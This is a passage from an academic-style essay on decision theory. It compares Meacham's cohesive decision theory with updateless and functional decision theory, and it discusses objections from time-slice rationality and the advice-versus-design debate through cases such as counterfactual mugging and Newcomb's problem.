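It is less clear that Gauthier's rule requires an actual commitment. On Greene's restatement, an agent should now do her part in a plan if following that plan maximized expected utility at some earlier time. This leaves open which earlier time counts, and the best plan changes from taking one box before the prediction to taking both after it.

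Gauthier later adopted a narrower view, on which an agent should carry out a plan only if she is then better off than if she had never committed to it. A farmer who promises to help with a neighbour's harvest in return for help with his own can meet this condition, because the exchange benefits him even after he has done his share. But if someone threatens revenge that would also harm her, and the threat fails, taking revenge leaves her worse off than if she had never made the threat. On this view she should not take revenge, and anyone who can predict that she won't will ignore the threat.

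Bratman writes about when it is rational to form intentions and when to keep them. Greene groups him with the others because he also defends norms of rationality by appealing to the good results of following them.

### Updateless decision theory

A similar idea appeared outside academic philosophy at about the same time. Meacham's draft of May 2009 already contains his rule, under the name "committal decision theory". That August, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) asked readers of the online forum LessWrong to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, which takes memories and sensory data as input and must return an output.

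Dai's algorithm searches the programs that might describe the world for places where they run the algorithm on the input it has received. It then returns the output that makes those programs turn out best by its preferences. It also takes into account any other program whose behaviour is logically tied to its own, such as a predictor's model of it. It does not use the input to revise the probabilities of the programs, which is why it was later called "updateless decision theory".

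Dai's first example is counterfactual mugging. A predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. On tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 on heads. Suppose the agent starts with $100, Omega is always right, and the coin has landed heads. Under standard decision theory, the agent should keep the money. Dai's algorithm still gives each side of the coin a probability of one half, so paying is worth 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050 and refusing is worth $100. An agent using the algorithm therefore pays, as would someone who followed the evidential version of Meacham's rule with the same initial credences.

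The 2009 proposal differs from Meacham's in that its algorithm chooses an output for the input it has received, not a plan for every input. This can make it harder for copies of an agent to coordinate. For example, one copy might receive the number 1 and another the number 2, and they win a prize only if they give different answers. They can succeed reliably by following a plan that covers both numbers, but an algorithm that takes into account only the number it received has no basis for choosing one answer over the other.

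Dai proposed choosing the whole plan in a post of February 2010. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formal statement of this later version, in which the algorithm scores every possible mapping f from inputs to outputs:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

The sum is over the ways the world might go. U(E) is the value of one such way, E, and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the algorithm implements f. The algorithm chooses the best mapping before it considers any input, and when an input arrives, it returns whatever that mapping assigns to it. The formula has the same structure as Meacham's first one, with mappings in place of comprehensive strategies.

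### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares name Meacham and Dai among those who had explored ideas similar to their own. In Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, an agent treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. They compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both work properly and add 6288 and 1048, both will show 7336, though neither affects the other. They call this kind of connection subjunctive dependence.

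When such an agent imagines taking both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, she also imagines that the predictor expected it. If the predictor is 99 per cent accurate, she expects $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking two, so she takes one. She doesn't need to know whether the prediction has already been made, so Greene suggests that the theory might solve the timing problem. She smokes in the lesion case because the lesion contains no model of her reasoning.

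Yudkowsky and Soares use binding to argue that the two cases are different. A causal theorist who could bind herself before the prediction would commit to taking one box, but she would refuse to bind herself not to smoke, because not smoking would not prevent cancer.

They say that their agents "simply act as they would have ideally precommitted to act", which is very close to how Meacham describes his rule. They prefer a version in which the agent chooses a whole policy, but their paper evaluates single acts because the difference does not affect its examples.

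The theory depends on a kind of reasoning that nobody fully understands. If the agent's function returns "one box", it does so by logical necessity, just as the two numbers necessarily sum to 7336. But to compare her options, she must work out what would be true if the function returned something else. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that she already has a diagram of what depends on the function. They describe learning to draw such a diagram from evidence as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

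### Copies and coordination

In a later online discussion, Sylvester Kollin suggested that the causal version of cohesive decision theory is basically updateless causal decision theory, and that the evidential version is basically updateless evidential decision theory. Dai agreed that they seem equivalent, but thought Meacham's theory lacks the idea of the agent as an algorithm that gives the same output wherever it is run. Dai added that updateless decision theory is more a promising direction than a finished theory, because nobody has found a rigorous formulation without serious open problems.

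The causal version of Meacham's rule and functional decision theory can give different answers when an agent deals with a copy of herself. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a woman and her exact psychological twin, who must each cooperate or defect without communicating. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A functional decision theorist cooperates, because she regards both choices as the output of the same function. The evidential version of Meacham's rule also favours cooperating, since her own strategy is evidence of her twin's. The causal version favours defecting if her strategy has no influence on her twin's.

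In a footnote, Meacham sketches a way to extend his rule to coordination between agents. A global comprehensive strategy assigns a comprehensive strategy to every possible agent. Each agent ranks the global strategies by her own utilities and by the ur-priors that, on the objective Bayesian view, everyone shares, and then does her part in the best one. (If she is unsure what those ur-priors are, she averages over the possibilities, as in the second formula.)

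This should help agents who want the same thing. The advisers all care only about Eve's good, so they would agree about which global strategies are acceptable. The adviser in charge of the thousandth piece could then recommend refusing it. But the twins each want money for themselves. On a causal ranking, each woman's favourite global strategy is the one in which she defects and her twin cooperates. If each does her part in her favourite strategy, both defect and get $1,000.

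## Whether to keep to the plan when the moment comes

Under cohesive decision theory, an agent ranks plans by her initial credences, which she may have abandoned long ago. Several people objected to Meacham that she should do what seems reasonable given her current credences.

Meacham calls this a natural worry but finds it hard to turn into a good argument. If "reasonable" means having the highest expected utility by her current credences, the objection assumes that standard decision theory is correct, which is in dispute. If it means whatever cohesive decision theory prescribes, she is already doing what is reasonable by her current credences, because those credences are part of her decision problem and the best strategy assigns an act to that problem. If the worry is instead why anyone should accept the rule, Meacham answers that we have reason to accept it to the extent that its prescriptions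 are intuitively correct.

### Paying after the coin has landed

Counterfactual mugging, in which Omega asks for money on heads and on tails rewards only those it predicts would have paid, is a hard test for this reply. The agent's gains and losses are:

| | Heads | Tails | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan to pay | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| Plan to refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, the plan to pay is better by $4,950. Once she knows that the coin landed heads, paying costs her $100 and brings her nothing.

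Under Meacham's rule, her evidence affects what she should do, since she learns from it that she is in the situation where the plan requires payment. But it has no effect on how she ranks the plans, and a critic who accepts the first point can still object to this.

The critic also doesn't have to assume standard decision theory. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent who is certain what situation she is in, and what each act would get her, should take the act that gets her the most. Someone could accept this and still reject every standard view about how to choose under uncertainty. An agent violates the principle if she pays Omega after seeing heads, or if she leaves the $1,000 in the transparent box.

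MacAskill's own example is more extreme. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, left a note saying that she put a bomb in the left of two boxes because she expected the agent to take the right one. Taking the right box costs $100. Under functional decision theory, the agent should take the left box and burn to death, because people who would do that almost never find a bomb there. The agent should also take the left box under the evidential version of Meacham's rule, unless the agent thinks dying would be worse than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

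Defenders of planning reply that she made an excellent bet and lost. But an ordinary gambler can no longer change his bet when he learns the result, whereas she can still take the other box.

Schwarz makes the same complaint with a less exotic case in *On Functional Decision Theory*. A man can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and he is certain he will never face a similar situation again. Under functional decision theory he should refuse, because blackmailers who predict people well tend to leave refusers alone. Schwarz replies that this man is already being blackmailed, so he can no longer choose to avoid blackmail. He also admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

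If Schwarz is right about that, both sides are open to the charge of begging the question, and we are left with Meacham's own test, which is whether the prescriptions are intuitively correct. His rule does well in Satan's Apple but badly in the mugging and the bomb cases.

### Whether a bad sequence shows a mistake

Defenders of standard decision theory still have to explain why its followers can foresee a disaster and yet act in ways that lead to it. Brian Hedden answers that people can foreseeably do badly over time without being irrational at any moment. He defends time-slice rationality, on which all basic requirements of rationality concern an agent at a single moment.

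Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, reaches this conclusion by asking what an agent's options are. Suppose a woman gives a friend with a headache some pills that she justifiably believes are painkillers but that are actually rat poison. In one sense of "ought", which depends on her beliefs, she did what she ought to have done. Hedden argues that her options must depend on her beliefs and desires too, and that she must be able to take them and believe that she can. He thinks that only the decisions she can make right now meet these conditions. On his view, a series of acts spread over time is therefore never an option for her, and it makes no sense to call the series rational or irrational.

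This supports the view of Arntzenius and colleagues that Eve is beyond reproach, but it is less effective against Meacham. He can agree that only single acts are rational or irrational, because his rule also evaluates acts one at a time. He and the standard theorist disagree about whether Eve must take the fiftieth piece, which is a single act. Meacham's second formula uses only her current credences, utilities and options, so it seems to meet Hedden's demand that what she ought to do depend on her present state of mind.

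Anthony DiGiovanni defends a stronger version of the outlook, on which an agent should do what is best from her present perspective. He treats the person who thinks about the transparent boxes in advance and the person who later sees inside them as two decision-makers with the same values but different evidence. If the earlier one can bind the later one to take only the large box, she should. But merely intending to take one box doesn't bind the later one, and DiGiovanni says it obligates her no more than endorsing a social norm obligates other people. Binding is also not always an advantage. Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* describes a case in which some causal theorists do worse if they can control all their choices at once.

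One objection is that the later person also wants the million. DiGiovanni replies that she can see whether the million is there, and leaving the $1,000 will not make it any more likely to be there. Another objection is that she is choosing a policy for such situations, and taking one box is the most profitable policy. He answers that taking one box is the most profitable policy only from the perspective of someone who doesn't know what the boxes contain, and she does.

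People often carry out intentions they are later tempted to drop. DiGiovanni thinks this is because something changes what they want when the time comes. Someone who has worked up the willpower to go to the gym would feel worse about turning back, and someone who promised to keep a secret would feel guilty about revealing it. He finds it hard to imagine feeling worse about taking both boxes when the money is in plain view.

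Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) isolates this difficulty. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a billionaire will pay someone a million dollars if at midnight she intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon that would make her ill for a day. She would be paid before the time came to drink, so she would then have no apparent reason to do it. If she foresees this, she may be unable to form the intention. Gauthier and McClennen think she should drink if she did well to adopt the plan, but many philosophers find that conclusion absurd.

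DiGiovanni accepts that it might be useful to convince oneself in advance that keeping to plans is rational. But this gives a reason only to someone who existed beforehand. If initial credences are ur-priors, there may never have been a time when the agent held them and could have wanted to commit. Meacham does not claim there was such a time, so he cannot justify his rule by saying the agent is keeping a commitment.

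DiGiovanni also discusses a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a driver will rescue a man stranded in the desert only if she expects him to pay her when they reach the city. In the desert, the man would gladly set up a bomb that would blow off his arm if he didn't pay, which raises the question of why he doesn't just pay. DiGiovanni compares this question to asking the man's mother, who values his life as much as he does and meets them in the city, to burn $5 because the frail and harmless driver demands it. The comparison leaves out the fact that the driver's prediction was about the man. Unlike his mother's willingness to burn money, his willingness to pay explains why he is alive.

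If rationality concerns only single moments, as time-slice rationality holds, it is puzzling that some sequences of choices look so foolish. Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, tries to explain why they do without deciding whether time-slice rationality is true. He imagines a game show with a beach holiday in one box and a skiing holiday in the other. A contestant who slightly prefers the beach looks irrational if she adds a $50 voucher to the beach box, then changes her mind and takes the skiing holiday without the voucher.

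In a second show, the contestant prefers a ranch holiday to a cruise, and there is a five-in-six chance that the ranch holiday is in box B. She puts the voucher in box B, learns that the ranch holiday is in box A, and takes box A. She too misses out on $50, but she seems only unlucky.

Doody's explanation is that people want to be able to tell flattering and believable stories about themselves. The first contestant could have hidden her change of mind by taking the beach holiday and the voucher, while the second could not have hidden her bad luck. This may explain why a change of mind looks foolish, but it is less helpful with Eve, who never changes her mind and whose expulsion would be a disaster even if nobody heard about it.

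Lenman (2017), in *Reasons without Humans*, criticises the fuller theory in Hedden's later book. In that theory, stable intentions are like a good memory, desirable but not required for rationality. Lenman objects that Hedden asks only whether people get things right and ignores how they do so. He imagines Professor Lucky, who forms all her beliefs and decisions at random and, by a fluke, always gets them right. She meets Hedden's requirements, but Lenman thinks she is plainly not rational. The example is just as much a problem for Meacham. His rule also settles which acts are right without saying how to reason, so Professor Lucky could satisfy it by the same fluke.

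Lenman adds that time-slice rationality suits belief better than action, because in belief we aim at truth, while in action we aim at things that last, such as a good life or a better world. But an agent can care about the distant future and still decide afresh at each moment. Eve, for example, cares about the final result throughout, yet under standard decision theory she takes every piece.

### When the agent will not follow the plan

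An agent who decides afresh can still think ahead. In sophisticated choice, she predicts what she will choose later and picks the best present act given that prediction. DiGiovanni allows for this when he says that someone may refuse an attractive offer because she expects her later self to use it badly.

Meacham gives the example of a drinker who is tempted by the local bar. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evening at the bar without drinking is worth 10 to her, an evening at home is worth 5, and an evening of drinking is worth −50. If she is 90 per cent confident that she would drink at the bar, going there has an expected utility of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−50) = −44. This is less than 5, so a sophisticated chooser stays at home.

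Under Meacham's rule, she should go. The rule scores each strategy on the supposition that she follows it, and going without drinking would get her 10. Her belief that she will probably drink is part of her decision problem, so another strategy has people with that belief stay at home, but it scores only 5. Meacham acknowledges this result as one of the rule's counterintuitive consequences.

A defender could point out that the rule also forbids her to drink at the bar, so she comes to harm only by disobeying it. That is little help while she is deciding whether to leave the house, if she knows she is likely to disobey. The rule would be easier to defend if she were truly unable to refrain. No strategy could then include going to the bar and not drinking, so the best strategy would be to stay at home. The rule gives bad advice because she could refrain but probably won't.

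Sophisticated choice does not help Eve. She can predict that she will take all the later pieces, but she also believes that refusing the present one would not change this, so the prediction gives her no reason to refuse. Unlike the drinker, who needs a rule that takes her likely failures into account, Eve needs one that lets her refuse a piece even though refusing it has no effect on her later choices.

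### Advice and design

Abram Demski, who is sympathetic to updateless decision theory, rejects the view that the two sides are answering different questions, one about the best act and the other about the best policy. He distinguishes between judging a decision rule as advice and judging it as a design. An adviser considers an agent's beliefs and options at one moment and asks which option is best. A designer asks how well a whole decision procedure would do on average if it were put into a situation.

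Demski thinks that the designer's approach gives a better account of what a decision problem is, because it shows when a procedure could not end up in the situation described. In the smoking lesion case, for example, smoking is supposed to be evidence of the lesion. But if everyone who follows causal decision theory smokes, then smoking is not evidence of the lesion among those people. The statistics do not apply to them, and he thinks it unfair to judge a procedure by what it does with false information. He calls a problem calibrated for a procedure if the agent's expectations match what happens when she uses it. He counts the transparent boxes problem as calibrated, and people who take only the large box do better there on average, as do people who pay in counterfactual mugging.

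This result depends on how strict the standard of calibration is. Demski also considers a stricter version, in which the agent's whole state of belief must be accurate whenever anyone consults her procedure, even if a predictor is only imagining her. A predictor then could not imagine her wrongly believing she is looking at a real million dollars. Demski says this version favours agents who act on their current beliefs. He prefers the looser version because it seems to cover more cases, but he thinks both capture something meaningful.

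He also concedes that a designer must supply a prior, which is a set of credences from before any evidence arrives. The standard theories need only the agent's present state. In counterfactual mugging, let p be the prior probability of heads. The plan to pay is better than the plan to refuse if:

10,000(1 − p) − 100p > 0

This holds if p is less than about 0.99. A designer who starts with a fair coin will build an agent who pays, and one who already knows that the coin landed heads will build an agent who refuses. The objection from current beliefs therefore becomes a question about how much the designer should know. Demski calls the need for a prior a real drawback. He also allows that an agent may reasonably refuse to pay if her concern is how things go in the actual world.

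Even with an agreed prior, the best design for an agent might sometimes lead it to perform the wrong act. MacAskill notes that one can evaluate acts, characters or sets of rules, and that a good character may lead someone to do the wrong thing. Demski replies that an agent is a collection of decisions with a common purpose, so good advice should not set one of those decisions against another. DiGiovanni would presumably deny that an agent's decisions at different times must share a purpose in this way.

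Schwarz doubts that an engineer would build an agent who follows functional decision theory. If someone planned to punish such agents, building one would be a mistake. In a world like ours, Schwarz would build a causal decision theorist who cares about other people and has a vengeful streak. She would cooperate with her twin because she cares about her twin, and she would refuse to pay a blackmailer because she would rather see him ruined. She would get many of the benefits of planning while deciding afresh each time, although she would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

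### Changing beliefs instead of the rule

A causal decision theorist might also arrive at the best plan if she were unsure where she was. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, begin with a Newcomb predictor who works by simulating the agent. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that she is the real person and that she is the simulation. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If she is the real person, it costs her $1,000. The expected advantage of taking one box is:

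0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

She therefore takes one box for purely causal reasons.

The same approach works for a predictor who is right only 75 per cent of the time. Cooper and colleagues model this predictor as tossing a coin. On heads it fills the opaque box at random, and on tails it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. The agent could then be the real person after heads, the real person after tails, or the simulation after tails. On one view of such cases, she should give each possibility a credence of one third. Taking one box then has an expected advantage of about $332,667 over taking both.

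Counterfactual mugging can be treated similarly if Omega simulates the agent only when the coin lands tails. An agent who seems to see heads might be the real person after heads or the simulation after tails. If she gives each a credence of one half, paying has an expected advantage of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, the same as before the toss. But this reasoning works only if she is not certain that the coin landed heads and would care about the real person's money even if she were the simulation. If she is certain of heads, she still has no causal reason to pay.

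Cooper and colleagues prove a more general result that does not require literal simulations. They consider problems in which other parts of the world, such as predictors or twins, depend on the agent's policy, which may involve choosing at random with set probabilities. If this dependence is differentiable, meaning roughly that it varies smoothly with those probabilities, then the agent can be assigned beliefs about where she is that make the ex ante best policy compatible with causal decision theory. They rank policies evidentially, by how good an outcome to expect given that the agent follows them.

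A policy is compatible if an agent who expects to follow it sees no causal advantage in doing anything else. Given the beliefs that Cooper and colleagues assign to the agent, a policy is compatible exactly when a tiny shift towards any act would not raise its ex ante value. The best policy is always compatible, but other policies can be too.

In one of their examples, Dorothea must cooperate with her twin Theodora or defect. Theodora chooses twice, with her memory of the first choice erased, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only Theodora defects. Her probability of cooperating is evidence about Theodora's, and the relation between the two is a smooth curve. Three policies are compatible with causal decision theory:

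| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Ex ante value |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | about 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | about 2.19 |

The last policy is the best available and the second is the worst. So a causal decision theorist with the right beliefs may follow the best plan, but the theorem doesn't require her to choose it over the worst one.

The smoothness condition also matters. Cooper and colleagues construct a problem with a sudden jump in the dependence, where the only best policy is incompatible with causal decision theory on any reasonable beliefs about location. They count beliefs as reasonable if the agent gives some credence to being any exact copy of herself that might exist, thinks her choice makes that copy more likely to act the same way, and gives no credence to being in a situation that cannot arise. Their results also assume that Theodora's two choices are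 statistically independent once her policy is fixed, and they show that this assumption is necessary too.
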